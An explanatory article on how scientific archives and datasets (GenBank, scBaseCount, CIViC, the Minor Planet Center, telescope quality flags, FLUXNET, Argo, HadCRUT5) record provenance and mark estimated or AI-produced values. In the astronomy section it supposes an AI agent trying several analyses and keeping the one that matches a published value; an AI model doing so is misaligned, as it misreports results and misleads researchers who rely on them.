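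Pop and colleagues cite a 2020 search by Steinegger and Salzberg that found more than 2,000,000 contaminated entries in GenBank. They also cite a 2019 study by Breitwieser and colleagues, which found that human DNA in bacterial genomes had created thousands of spurious proteins. Gene-finding software reads the human fragment as a bacterial gene and predicts a protein from it. If the same fragment turns up in a second bacterial genome, the two predictions match, and the protein appears to be real and shared by both species. Pop and colleagues think whole protein families may have come about this way. Foreign DNA can also disrupt diagnostic tests, because a test built from a contaminated bacterial genome might respond to the patient's own DNA.

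Computers can search for these fragments because each one closely matches the genome it came from, but a wrong function label leaves no comparable sign in the sequence.

### What GenBank accepts

The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), the American agency that runs GenBank, requires submitters to have determined their sequences directly, according to its *GenBank Submission Types*. It refuses sequences without a physical counterpart, such as a consensus sequence, which combines the most common unit at each position across many real sequences and may match none of them.

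GenBank puts work on other people's sequences in a separate class called Third Party Annotation. This class accepts new annotations of existing sequences and sequences derived or assembled by computer. The underlying data must already be in GenBank, and a peer-reviewed journal must have published the analysis. An agent that relabelled ten thousand public genomes therefore could not deposit the results as ordinary GenBank records, and it could not deposit them as Third Party Annotation until a peer-reviewed journal had published the analysis.

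GenBank's experiment and inference labels let a submitter distinguish a tested function from a predicted one. These labels are important because GenBank requires direct determination only for the sequence. The annotation only has to come from the submitter, who may have taken it straight from a similarity search. Most of the errors that Schnoes and colleagues found could have entered GenBank without breaking its rules.

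NCBI last updated the conditions in April 2026, and they do not mention AI. They would still exclude a model-generated genome that has no physical counterpart. If a laboratory built the DNA from the model's design and then sequenced it, the resulting sequence would seem to qualify. Requiring a physical molecule is reasonable for an archive of observations, but a user might also want to know that the molecule did not come from nature.

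The rule's main weakness is that GenBank has to rely on the submitter's word about where a sequence came from, as biological archives generally do. A fabricated sequence uses the same four letters as a real one. A submitter who ticks the wrong box, or who doesn't know that an agent filled a gap in the assembly, can break the rule unnoticed as easily as a forger can.

Generated genomes have proper uses, such as testing whether software can identify a rare microbe when the right answer is known. Sufi (2026), in *Agentic AI for trustworthy synthetic microbial genomics*, proposes that nine specialised agents check such genomes before release. One would record the model version, settings and random seed, and another would look for sequences copied from the training data. If tools disagreed about the species, an expert would decide, and no genome would be released until its provenance record was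 complete. The system is only a design, illustrated with an imaginary plasmid, and Sufi leaves comparing it with an ordinary fixed pipeline to future work. It would also check only genomes whose producers chose to use it.

### How SRAgent builds scBaseCount

AI agents already curate sequence data on a large scale outside the archives. One example uses data from single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in individual cells. Laboratories deposit the raw output in NCBI's Sequence Read Archive (SRA), but they process it with different software and settings, so their published counts are hard to combine. *scBaseCamp* (Youngblut, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of this public data, reprocessed uniformly. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, now calls the collection scBaseCount.

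Agents decide which datasets to include and how to describe them. Arc Institute's *SRAgent* documents the software, a hierarchy of language-model agents. The top agent receives a request such as "Obtain recent single cell RNA-seq datasets", possibly limited to pigs or maize, and searches the archive. It passes the results to a second agent, which converts NCBI's internal identifiers into SRX accessions, the archive's permanent numbers for experiments.

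For each experiment, the second agent answers a fixed set of questions. Some are about whether the data are suitable, including whether they really come from single-cell RNA sequencing and which laboratory kit produced them. Others cover the biology, including the organism, tissue, disease, treatment and cell line. The system can query NCBI's databases, read the archive's web pages, or examine some of the sequence data directly, so it does not have to rely only on what the depositor wrote. It keeps a database of the experiments it has already processed so that it can skip them next time.

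A conventional program called STARsolo, which anyone can rerun, then matches the raw reads in qualifying datasets to genes and counts them. The language model writes the descriptions but doesn't produce the counts, so a sample's counts can still be correct even if the agent misidentifies its tissue.

In Arc Institute's *Arc Virtual Cell Atlas launches, combining data from over 300 million cells* (2025), one of the developers said that the agents worked continuously in the background, replacing manual curation. The first release had more than 230 million cells from 21 organisms. The January 2026 release has more than 502 million cells from 27 organisms and 75 tissues, according to Arc Institute's *scBaseCount*. The software company Lamin has since published a searchable copy, and Lamin's *Simpler queries for the 2.5B transcriptional profiles* lists the January release as the current one.

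SRAgent does not change the SRA. Its documented archive tools only search, read or download, and it writes only to its user's own database. The finished collection is a derived product kept in separate cloud storage. Each sample from the SRA keeps its SRX accession, so a user who doubts a label can check what the laboratory deposited. Some datasets were never in the SRA, and people processed those by hand. Arc Institute gave them a new prefix, NRX, which prevents anyone from mistaking them for archive records.

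The separation also makes mistakes easier to undo. Arc largely replaced its 2025 release with the 2026 one and told users to treat the old release as superseded. If the agents had written their labels into the SRA, someone would have had to find and reverse each wrong label, and readers could not have distinguished the agents' descriptions from the depositors'.

### How accurate the agents' labels are

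Arc Institute documents a systematic error in SRAgent's disease labels. SRAgent takes the disease from the abstract for the whole study, so if the abstract says the study is about COVID-19, every sample may be labeled "COVID-19", including those from healthy controls.

Suppose a study has 20 patients and 10 healthy controls, and a researcher compares all 30 samples, each labeled "COVID-19", with healthy samples from elsewhere. Because a third of the supposed patients are healthy, the measured difference in gene activity will be, on average, two-thirds of its real size. Adding more studies with the same proportion of mislabeled controls would not correct this. The error arose because the agent applied a description of the whole study to each person in it, although the abstract and the measurements were accurate.

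Arc warns users about this, and Lamin has kept the warning in its copy, where it lists the field as "study-level disease annotations". But Lamin's example search, for human brain samples linked to glioblastoma, a brain cancer, would also return any healthy brain tissue from the same studies. A program reading the field gets only the word "glioblastoma", without the warning in the documentation.

SRAgent handles uncertainty better in another field, which records whether an experiment also measured proteins with tagged antibodies. When the agent finds any mention of such tags in a record, it enters "maybe", so the user knows that it found a hint but did not confirm it.

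The collection's counts and labels have to be tested separately. Youngblut and colleagues used studies of whole cells and of isolated cell nuclei to show that uniform processing reduces artefacts from inconsistent software choices, which supports the counts. SRAgent comes with a script for evaluating the labels, but its documentation gives no scores.

The data company Rancho BioSciences has published scores for a related task. Rancho sells expert data curation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that experts do better than agents. In *AI-ready data starts with data quality*, Keel, Karim and Ruff gave language-model agents the same scientific questions and three descriptions of the same single-cell datasets: the raw record from NCBI's Gene Expression Omnibus, scBaseCount's version, and a version by expert curators. They then measured how well the agents picked out the relevant samples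 and studies.

| Description used | Relevant samples found (recall) | Returned samples that were relevant (precision) | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| scBaseCount | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Expert curation | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The experts' lead favours Rancho, so it would need confirmation from someone with no commercial interest in the result. The comparison between the first two rows is more informative. With scBaseCount's labels, searches found many more of the right samples, but 27 per cent of what they returned was wrong, compared with 18 per cent without those labels. Study-level disease labels could produce this pattern because they attach a searchable term to patients and controls alike, but the averages alone cannot confirm that they did. The scores also reflect mistakes made by the other agents that ran the searches, so they are not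 error rates for SRAgent's labels.

Finding more studies is probably worth the extra false hits for someone assembling a first reading list, but less so when nobody reads the list. Arc Institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative* describes the atlas, which is based on scBaseCount, as training data for models that predict how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. A model trained on mislabelled samples could reproduce the error in its predictions, and tracing a prediction back to the samples behind it is much harder than tracing D back to B. Pop and colleagues note that language and image models can deteriorate when trained repeatedly on other models' output, and that the extent of this in biology is largely unexplored.

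### Rules for AI-assisted curation

CIViC, an open database on what particular mutations mean for cancer patients, permits far less automation than Arc does. Version 1.0 of its *AI Editorial Policies*, from December 2025, allows contributors to use AI to correct their grammar, search for papers, and suggest standard terms. Contributors may have AI draft a summary of a paper only after they have read the paper themselves, and they must then check every point in the draft against it. Editors may use AI to flag suspicious entries, but a person makes each decision.

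CIViC's policy forbids submissions that AI wrote entirely or mostly, and any judgement about a mutation's clinical importance that goes beyond the published evidence. It also bans creating entries in bulk unless the CIViC team has approved it in a controlled setting, because many unsupervised additions could overwhelm the reviewers. An agent that gathered material from outside sources and filled in records by itself, roughly as SRAgent does, would break this rule. The stricter approach makes sense for CIViC because its entries go into the main record and may influence research on treatment. It is also feasible because experts review each entry before approving it, which would be impossible for 502 million cells.

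In one of CIViC's examples of misconduct, a contributor asks ChatGPT about a mutation in the cancer gene *TP53* and gets a plausible answer with invented citations. The contributor then finds a real paper that mentions the mutation, attaches its identifier to the chatbot's text, and guesses the remaining fields. A simple reference check would miss the problem because the paper exists and concerns the right mutation. An editor would have to compare the statement with the paper.

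If a CIViC editor suspects unchecked AI output, the contributor must show that the content is based on real sources, and repeated or serious violations can lead to suspension. But contributors do not yet have to declare AI use when they submit. They only have to be open about it if it is relevant or someone asks. The policy says an "AI assistance used" checkbox may be added later. Without one, users cannot tell which entries were AI-assisted, and if a particular model turned out to make a characteristic mistake, curators would have no list of entries to recheck.

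InterPro's labels on AI-written text provide that separation. Pop and colleagues praise InterPro for flagging its AI-written summaries, most of which describe protein families from PANTHER, one of the collections that InterPro combines. Readers can see that a language model wrote the text and can go to the underlying data instead. The label doesn't indicate whether the text is correct.

Wood and colleagues, most of whom work on biological databases, want AI to do the routine work of finding relevant papers, recognising the names of genes and chemicals, extracting candidate facts and suggesting standard terms, while curators evaluate the results. Existing systems have trouble with complex relationships between facts, and giving a model the source text reduces its errors without eliminating them. Wood and colleagues therefore call for shared test sets, common ways of scoring the tools, and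 guidelines for disclosing how people and AI divide the work. Their paper is a proposal and does not measure how many errors curators catch when they review AI suggestions all day.

Curators probably want help because there is so much to read. They roughly estimate that two to three million papers contain facts suitable for these databases. Divided among 100 to 200 curators, that is between 10,000 and 30,000 papers each, including those already curated. If people can check only part of what AI extracts, they should check the experimentally supported annotations first, because software will copy a mistake in one of them to hundreds of other proteins.

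## Astronomical archives: a mistaken asteroid and the marking of altered pixels

Wrong enzyme labels can stay in a sequence database for years, but in January 2025 astronomers removed a false asteroid from their main catalogue in less than 17 hours. The catalogue belongs to the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which collects asteroid and comet measurements from around the world and computes the objects' orbits. On 2 January it announced an asteroid called 2018 CN41, whose orbit came within 240,000 km of Earth, closer than the Moon. The object was Elon Musk's Tesla Roadster, which SpaceX had launched in February 2018 as the test cargo of its first Falcon Heavy rocket. The car was still attached to the rocket's upper stage.

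### How the car entered the catalogue

Survey telescopes photograph the same part of the sky several times a night. An object that moves between pictures gives a short run of positions called a tracklet, which is usually too short to determine an orbit. The Minor Planet Center keeps unmatched tracklets in its Isolated Tracklet File, which anyone can download. Outsiders can propose that several tracklets belong to one object, as the center's *Identifications* explains.

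A Turkish amateur astronomer did this for 2018 CN41. Astronomy's *Astronomers just deleted an asteroid* (2025) calls the amateur G., who asked not to be named. In their spare time, G. had written software to search the center's public observations for tracklets that might belong to the same object. One of its candidates combined detections by several surveys, including the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona and Pan-STARRS and ATLAS in Hawaii. G. fitted an orbit to the positions, saw how close it came to Earth and submitted the link.

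The center's deletion notice, quoted in Green Matters' *Scientists Found a New 'Asteroid' Orbiting Too Close to Earth* (2025), confirms this account. The center first received the object as a link between tracklets from three nights, and further tracklets then fitted the same orbit. The telescopes had measured a real object and G.'s software had correctly joined the measurements, so only the label "asteroid" was wrong. No AI agent is known to have been involved.

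The center's automated tests were unlikely to catch this kind of mistake. The Minor Planet Center's *Criteria for Accepting or Rejecting Identifications* currently requires tracklets from at least three nights, spread over at least three days. The software then fits an orbit to the positions and checks how closely they follow it and how precisely they determine it. A car coasting around the Sun moves under gravity just as an asteroid does, so it can pass all of these tests.

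A separate program, sat_id, compares observed positions with those of known spacecraft. The center's director, Matthew Payne, told Astronomy that observers recognised the car when it launched in 2018 and that the center labelled it correctly then. But sat_id failed to find the car in the later observations that G. linked. A further review also missed it, because most spacecraft in the list orbit the Earth and this one orbits the Sun. The car's path, out past the orbit of Mars and back, was also unusual for a spacecraft because the launch was a test with no destination.

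### Why the correction was quick

G. was the first to have doubts, because the center's three-dimensional plot of the orbit looked like a spacecraft's route to Mars. G. looked for a known mission with matching dates, found none, and almost concluded that the asteroid was real, but asked a mailing list of asteroid observers to be sure. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks spacecraft, quickly identified the rocket stage, and G. reported the mistake to the center's help desk.

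The center published the deletion at 16:13 UT on 3 January, according to The Watchers (2025). Smithsonian Magazine's *An Amateur Astronomer Seemingly Spotted a New Asteroid* (2025) quotes the notice's explanation that the orbit matched object 2018-017A, which is the official designation of the Falcon Heavy stage. The center had announced the asteroid in one numbered electronic circular and retracted it in another, so people who followed the announcement could see the retraction. According to the Minor Planet Center's *Newsletter* (2025) for April, the center also keeps a public list of retired designations, with the reason for each, and never reuses them. Someone with an old copy of the catalogue can therefore find out what happened to 2018 CN41.

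This was possible because the observations were public, so anyone could recompute the orbit and compare it with a spacecraft's. The center also had a submitter who could explain where the link came from and who, in this case, asked for the correction.

Luck helped too, because the car was so famous that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory already included it in Horizons, its public database of orbits. Operators of spacecraft far from Earth have no general duty to publish their trajectories. The center has made similar mistakes with less famous objects. In 2007 it designated the European probe Rosetta as an asteroid, and between 2020 and 2022 it listed and then deleted at least four more spacecraft. In August 2025 it deleted 2024 BY15, a rocket's upper stage from a 1976 launch. McDowell worries that enough such entries could distort estimates of the asteroid threat, or that a space agency might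 spend a billion dollars on a probe to a supposed asteroid that turns out to be a rocket.

The same features would help if an AI agent proposed a false link between genuine observations. They would be less useful if an agent invented the positions, since anyone who recomputed the orbit would use the same invented numbers. In the car's case, independent telescopes had supplied the positions. G. also looked at a plot and asked for a second opinion, which an agent submitting hundreds of links might not do unless someone told it to.

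### Who may submit measurements from old images

In 2025 the Minor Planet Center tightened its rules for people who measure asteroid positions in other observatories' archived images. Its *Newsletter* (2025) for September explains that larger public archives and new software had made such measurements much easier to produce, and that keeping their quality high had become harder. If nobody else observed an asteroid around the same time, a single bad position can change its calculated orbit and its calculated chance of hitting Earth.

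A newcomer must now contact a committee of volunteer experts before submitting measurements from a listed archive, such as that of the Hubble space telescope or the Pan-STARRS ground survey. The responsible member advises on how to extract and check the data and helps review the first submission. The Minor Planet Center holds the measurements in a queue until the committee has verified the contributor, according to the center's October *Newsletter* (2025). This queue is a staging area, where records wait for checks before they enter the public archive. The submission format has separate fields for the submitter, the observers and the people who made the measurements.

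Neither newsletter mentions AI. The committee verifies a contributor once for each observatory code, after which the contributor may submit as usual. An astronomer could therefore be verified for their own method and later hand the measuring to an agent, apparently without needing a new review. The Minor Planet Center's *Newsletter* (2025) for December reports that the center received 47.4 million observations in 2025, so reviewing every measurement would be impractical. But the center could ask verified contributors to report a change of software or the use of an agent, and review a new sample when they do.

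### Reading a data-quality value

Images need a different kind of marking, because a single image contains millions of measurements and only some may be bad. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore, which runs science operations for the Hubble and James Webb telescopes, publishes each calibrated image with a data-quality array, a second grid containing one number for every pixel. STScI's *2.2 WFC3 File Structure* explains that files from one Hubble camera store the image, the estimated errors and the quality values in separate arrays, so flagging a pixel does not change its measurement.

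Each quality value is a sum of powers of two, and each power has its own meaning. Suppose a Webb pixel has the value 268,435,462. The largest power of two that fits is 268,435,456, which leaves 6, and 6 is 4 plus 2. No other set of different powers of two gives the same total. STScI lists the meanings in its reference guide for Webb:

| Bit | Value | Set in this pixel? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
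| 0 | 1 | No | Do not use |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | Pixel saturated during the exposure |
| 2 | 4 | Yes | Jump detected during the exposure |
| 3–27 | 8 to 134,217,728 | No | Other conditions, such as a dead or hot pixel |
| 28 | 268,435,456 | Yes | Brightness estimated because data were missing or bad |
| 29–31 | 536,870,912 and above | No | Other conditions |

A saturated pixel has received more light than it can record. A jump is a sudden rise in the signal during an exposure, usually caused by a cosmic ray (a fast particle from space) hitting the detector. The pixel in the example had both problems, and its brightness in the image is an estimate.

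A pixel can carry several flags at once, so this system avoids the ambiguity of NOAA's climate flag E. According to STScI's *Data Quality Information*, each processing step in the Roman Space Telescope pipeline adds its flags to the existing ones without replacing them.

The user still has to decide which flags matter. For Roman images, STScI recommends excluding every pixel marked "do not use" and judging the other flags by the needs of the study. Its sample code for selecting good pixels checks only the "do not use" bit. The same check would keep the Webb pixel above, and its estimated value would enter the analysis as if it were a measurement. By default, some steps of Webb's own software reject any pixel with a flag. Entering 6 makes these steps accept saturation and jumps, but they would still reject this pixel because of bit 28. Entering "None" makes them ignore the quality array.

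An agent also needs the right table for each instrument. The value 4 means a jump in Webb data but a bad detector pixel in data from Hubble's Wide Field Camera 3, according to STScI's *2.2 WFC3 File Structure*. Webb files reduce the risk of confusion by including a table that defines their bits. Categories also vary between archives. Legacy Surveys' *DR9 bitmasks*, which lists the codes for a large ground-based sky survey, includes a bit for interpolated pixels, whose values come from neighbouring ones.

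Flags can also disappear when software combines images. Roman's mosaics, which join many exposures into one picture, have no quality array by default, because one mosaic pixel may come from several original pixels. The software leaves out pixels marked "do not use", but to see the other flags, users must find out which exposures contributed to that part of the mosaic and open their files. Users who run the mosaic software themselves can have it combine the flags into a new array.

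### Processing history, raw files and an AI-denoised image

A quality flag can mark a value as an estimate, but it can't identify the program that made it. Webb's files record part of that history in their headers, the block of text at the start of each file. Every processing step has a keyword with the value COMPLETE, SKIPPED or FAILED, and a missing keyword means that nobody attempted the step. S_PXREPL, for example, records whether the software replaced pixels. The calibration files used in these steps must include their author and whether they came from a simulation, ground tests or in-flight measurements, with a separate label for dummy files.

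These records depend on the software that writes them. If an agent opened a finished image and changed a thousand brightness values without updating the flags or the header, the file would still describe the original processing. The raw data offer some protection. STScI's *JWST Science Data Overview* describes four stages of Webb data, beginning with uncalibrated files from single exposures. An astronomer who distrusts a processed image can rerun the pipeline from those files and compare the results. Webb's data archive also keeps astronomers' contributions in separate collections, called High-Level Science Products, so a contributed image does not replace the observatory's own.

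The International Virtual Observatory Alliance, which sets common standards for astronomical archives, has a more general provenance model with three main parts. An entity is a thing, such as an image or a file of settings. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent is a person or organisation responsible for them, so the word does not mean the same as in "AI agent".

Suppose an astronomer uses a neural network to remove noise from a calibrated picture of a galaxy. The picture and the file containing the trained network are entities. The denoising run is an activity, described by its date, software version and settings, and it produces a third entity, the cleaned picture. The astronomer is the agent responsible. If an AI agent chose the settings, a sensible record would name its model and version in the description of the run and keep the astronomer as the responsible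 party.

Unlike the AI-retouched oriole, the cleaned galaxy image has a record that traces the trained network back to the pictures it learned from. If the cleaned image shows a faint spiral arm that is absent from the original, a curator could check whether the training set consisted mostly of spiral galaxies.

The provenance record would not identify the altered pixels. But a denoising network may change every pixel, and flagging them all would give the user little more information than a note in the header. It is safer to publish the cleaned image as a derived product, with a link to the original. A later section traces similar links for single numbers in a laboratory notebook.

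### What agents missed when they reproduced astronomy papers

Even a complete list of files and programs may leave out a choice that changes the result. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having language-model agents reproduce published astronomy studies from public data. One agent read the paper, and others planned the work, wrote the code, checked the results and settled disagreements. An earlier project, *ReplicationBench* (2025), also had agents replicate astrophysics papers, and expert reviewers found many kinds of failure.

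Thirteen of the papers had appeared in *Nature*. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of them left at least one choice to the reader. One did not give the number of angular bins used to divide its data, and another omitted the version of its image-fitting software. The list of these gaps came from two rounds with different models, and a human expert reviewed every item that remained.

The figure of 11 out of 13 is less serious than it sounds, because a single unsettled choice was enough for a paper to be counted, and such a choice may hardly affect the paper's conclusions. Wang and colleagues also warn that the items are not proven errors and that some may come from garbled text extraction.

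They also measured the effect of such choices in a 2022 study by Rix and colleagues of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every attempt by the agents reproduced the study's main finding, that stars poor in heavy elements are concentrated towards the centre. But when the agents applied the paper's selection rule, they got nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000. The agents also could not reliably reproduce the published spread of these stars, about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or roughly 8,800 light years.

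Wang and colleagues then listed the choices that the method left open: three ways to select the stars, two ways to treat the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct the distances. This gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. They fixed all 12 in advance and did not use the published value to choose among them. All 12 ran successfully, with answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one was about 2.70.

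The matching analysis included the distance correction. Astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, the small shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds. The Gaia space telescope's parallaxes are slightly too small on average, and Rix and colleagues gave a correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds. The correction greatly changes the calculated distance of a faraway star. For example, correcting a parallax from 0.125 to 0.145 milliarcseconds reduces the distance from 8 kiloparsecs to 6.9.

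The agents had read the correction in the paper, but they did not recognise that it belonged in the later calculation until the 12 results made its effect obvious. An experienced astronomer would probably have made the connection from the subject alone. The test covers one quantity in one paper, and Wang and colleagues leave the models' names, their settings and the number of runs blank, so it is hard to tell whether current models would make the same mistake.

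The agents worked on downloaded copies and changed nothing in the Gaia archive. If an agent did deposit such a result, an error-free run would be poor evidence that the number was right, since all 12 analyses ran without errors. Agreement with the published value would not be enough either, because an agent could try several analyses and keep the one that matched. The deposit would need to record how the agent selected the stars, which part of the sky it left out, whether it corrected the parallaxes, and what results the other analyses gave.

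## Gap-filling in climate and ecosystem records

An astronomer can often leave a bad pixel out of an analysis, but a researcher who needs a yearly total or a global average has to account for every gap. So climate and ecosystem scientists routinely estimate missing values, and they have developed ways to mark the estimates, publish their uncertainty and keep the original data available.

### Why half-hours go missing at a FLUXNET tower

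FLUXNET is a worldwide network of towers that measure how much carbon dioxide, water and energy ecosystems exchange with the air. *The FLUXNET2015 dataset and the ONEFlux processing pipeline for eddy covariance data* (Pastorello, Trotta and colleagues, 2020) describes a release with data from 212 sites. Instruments on each tower record the vertical wind and the CO₂ concentration 10 to 20 times a second. If the rising air contains more CO₂ than the sinking air, the ecosystem is releasing the gas. Software turns these readings into one figure for each half-hour, or each hour at some sites.

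Some half-hours are missing because an instrument or the power failed, and quality checks remove others. Calm air causes more gaps. The method relies on turbulence to carry CO₂ up past the sensors, but on a calm night the gas can drift away sideways, so the tower records too little of it. FLUXNET's software therefore discards readings taken below a minimum level of turbulence, along with the first half-hour after a calm spell, when the wind can flush out CO₂ that built up under the trees.

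These gaps would bias a simple average, because plants take up CO₂ by day and the ecosystem releases it at night. Suppose a forest takes up 10 units in each of 24 daytime half-hours and releases 4 units in each of 24 at night. Its true average uptake is 3 units per half-hour. If calm air removes half the night's readings, the average of the remaining 36 is 5.3, which is 78 per cent too high. Estimating the missing half-hours from similar nights corrects most of this error.

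### How FLUXNET fills a gap and marks the estimate

FLUXNET requires site teams to submit their carbon data without filling the gaps. The central team then applies the same methods to every site, so nobody bases new estimates on a site's own estimates.

To fill a gap, the software looks for half-hours with a measured exchange and similar sunlight, air temperature and humidity. It searches as short a period as possible, because leaves and soil moisture change with the season. Suppose a reading is missing at 12:30 on a July day, and five nearby half-hours had similar weather. The software enters the average of their values, −13.1, −14.4, −12.9, −13.8 and −13.8, which is −13.6, where a minus sign means uptake. If the thermometer also failed, the software can match sunlight alone. If it has no weather readings, it has to use exchange values measured close in time to the gap.

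Each value has a quality code beside it. Code 0 means measured, and 1, 2 and 3 mean filled with high, medium and low confidence. Confidence falls as more weather readings are missing and the search period grows. These rows are invented to show how the codes work:

| Time | CO₂ exchange (µmol per m² per second) | Code | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 12:00 | −14.2 | 0 | Measured |
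| 9 July, 12:30 | −13.6 | 1 | Sensor fault, filled from five half-hours with similar weather |
| 10 July, 02:00 | 4.1 | 1 | Air too still, filled from windier nights with similar weather |
| 21 July, 15:00 | −9.8 | 2 | Thermometer also failed, filled by matching sunlight over a longer period |
| 3 August, 10:30 | −8.0 | 3 | Power failure with no weather readings, filled from a much longer period |

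The same digits have other meanings elsewhere in the dataset. For weather variables such as air temperature, FLUXNET also uses estimates from ERA-Interim, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a forecasting model. Software adjusts these estimates to the site by comparing them with the tower's readings. The final temperature series fills gaps with the similar-weather estimate where confidence is high and with ERA-Interim otherwise. In that series, code 2 means the value came from ERA-Interim.

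In the daily to yearly files, the code is the proportion of half-hours that were either measured or filled with high confidence, according to the user guide, Pastorello's *FLUXNET2015 dataset and the ONEFlux processing pipeline* (2020). A program that keeps only rows with code 0 would select real measurements from the half-hourly file but the days with the worst data from the daily file. A day can also get the top score without any measurements if every half-hour was filled with high confidence. As with Webb and Hubble images, an agent needs the definitions for the particular file. AmeriFlux, the network's American branch, still uses FLUXNET's definitions in its own FLUXNET product.

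### Estimated values in Argo and NOAA records

Argo is an international fleet of floats that drift through the oceans and measure temperature and salinity at different depths. Argo's *Reference tables* lists separate codes for a changed value (5), an estimated value (8) and a missing value (9). Argo also stores a reading and its adjusted version in separate fields. When experts later decide that a reading is bad and cannot be corrected, they leave the adjusted field empty.

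Each profile, the set of readings from one trip through the water, also gets a grade from A to F for its percentage of good values. In Argo's worked example, a profile has 50 good or probably good readings, 7 bad ones and 3 missing ones. Missing readings are ignored, so the score is 50 out of 57, or 87.7 per cent, which is a B. But estimated values count as good. If software replaced the seven bad readings with estimates coded 8, the score would rise to 100 per cent and the grade to A without any new measurements. Argo limits the risk by using code 8 in only one type of file, and each estimate would still carry its code, but a user who looked only at the grade would miss the estimates.

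NOAA's daily station file has no code for an interpolated temperature. The nearest of its ten measurement flags is P, which NOAA uses for values that two older collections identified as "missing presumed zero". That flag would be wrong for an estimate based on neighbouring stations. An agent that wanted to be open about filling a gap would have to leave the missing-value code, −9999, in place and put the estimate in a separate file.

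The monthly American records can mark estimates only with the ambiguous flag E described earlier, but they are more precise about partly observed months. In NOAA's *U.S. Historical Climatology Network Monthly (USHCN) Version 2.5.0* (2014), the letters a to i show how many days are missing from a monthly mean. NOAA regularly reprocessed these records, and each new version overwrote the last one online. Researchers could therefore check whether a month had been an estimate in an earlier version only if they had saved a copy.

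### HadCRUT5 with and without infilling

HadCRUT5, produced by Britain's Met Office and the University of East Anglia, records global surface temperature since 1850. It comes in two versions. According to CEDA, a British environmental data archive, the software first puts station readings on a grid and combines them with sea surface temperatures. This produces the non-infilled version, which has values only where somebody took measurements. For the infilled version, a statistical method called a Gaussian process then estimates values for empty cells from the measured ones, based on how closely temperatures at different distances usually vary together. According to *An Updated Assessment of Near‐Surface Temperature Change From 1850* (2021), the method fills a region only if the measurements are informative about it, so a few gaps remain.

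The two versions differ most in the early decades. In *Imputing Missing Near-Surface Air Temperature using Graph Attention Networks*, Weber, Guillot and colleagues (2026) found measurements in 21 per cent of the grid cells in the 1850s and 69 per cent in the decade to 2014. Of the 2,664 cells, 330, mostly in Antarctica and the high Arctic, had no measurement in any month.

The main reason to fill these cells is that the poorly measured regions have warmed at a different rate from the rest. Weber and colleagues note that the Arctic has warmed nearly four times as fast as the world since 1979. Leaving a region out of a global average amounts to assuming it warmed as much as the rest. Suppose a region covering 5 per cent of the Earth warmed by 4 °C and everywhere else warmed by 1 °C. The true average is 1.15 °C, but without the region it is 1.00 °C. Even a poor estimate of 3 °C for the region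 would bring the average to 1.10 °C. The 2021 HadCRUT5 paper reported greater recent warming than the dataset's previous version, partly because the new version represented the Arctic better.

Infilling produces smooth temperature patterns in places with little data. Climate Data Guide's *Global land-ocean surface temperature data* generally recommends the infilled version for comparisons with climate models and other global records, and the non-infilled version for users who want to avoid smoothing, or false confidence in regions such as Antarctica. The Met Office's *HadCRUT.5.1.0.0 Data Download* offers both but treats the infilled version as the principal one.

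The non-infilled version also lets other researchers try different gap-filling methods. Climate Data Guide's *Global surface temperature* describes a dataset that fills its gaps with a statistical model designed to better handle uneven warming and melting sea ice. The Met Office also keeps superseded releases online, such as *HadCRUT.5.1.0.0 (previous version)*, so anyone can check which data an earlier analysis used.

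### How single estimates remove extremes

Filling gaps with the best available predictions makes a series vary less than the weather did. Suppose a temperature series has variance σ², a fraction m of its values is missing at random, and someone fills the gaps with regression estimates from neighbouring stations. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variance, the filled values vary by only R²σ². The rest of the real variation is the part that nobody could predict, and it is absent from the filled values. Measured and filled values have the same average, so the variance of the completed series is

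(1 − m)σ² + mR²σ² = σ²[(1 − m) + mR²].

If 30 per cent of the values are missing (m = 0.3) and the predictions that replace them explain 60 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.6), the variance is multiplied by 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.88, a fall of 12 per cent.

The effect on extremes is greater. The filled values have a standard deviation of √0.6, or about 0.77, times the true one, so a value two true standard deviations above average is 2.58 standard deviations above average in the filled data. If temperatures are normally distributed, about 23 of every 1,000 missing days were at least that hot, but the filled series has only about 5. Days more than three true standard deviations above average become about 25 times rarer.

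Gap-filling can create a false trend when the estimates include fewer very hot days than the measurements do, because measurement coverage usually improves over time. If 60 per cent of the values are estimates in an early decade and 10 per cent in a recent one, the recorded share of very hot days can rise from 1.2 to 2.1 per cent even if the climate stays the same.

In *Generative deep learning improves reconstruction of global historical climate records*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested kriging, a standard method that estimates each missing value as a weighted average of measured ones. They took a complete reanalysis, hid the cells that HadCRUT5 lacks, added realistic measurement errors and filled the gaps with kriging. The resulting temperatures varied too little over time, especially in the Arctic and Antarctic.

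Error bars shrink too, as in the first section's example of ten stations, and can end up smaller than if there had been no gaps. For 1,000 independent instrument readings with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the standard error of the mean is 5/√1000, or 0.158 °C. If 300 of them are replaced by regression estimates with R² = 0.6 and the researcher treats those as readings, the same formula gives 0.148 °C, because the filled series has a smaller standard deviation. The real standard error is about 0.171 °C, because the estimates have errors of their own and the regression was fitted to only 700 readings.

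### Multiple imputation and the spread of estimates

Multiple imputation avoids both problems by producing several completed copies of the data. In each copy, the software adds a random error of realistic size to every prediction. These errors restore the missing variation, so each copy has about the right number of extremes. The copies differ only where values were estimated.

The researcher runs the same analysis on all M copies and averages the answers. The statistician Donald Rubin worked out the total variance of that average:

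T = W + (1 + 1/M)B.

W is the variance within copies, the average of the squared standard errors from the M analyses. B is the variance between copies, which measures how much the M answers differ. The 1/M term accounts for the limited number of copies.

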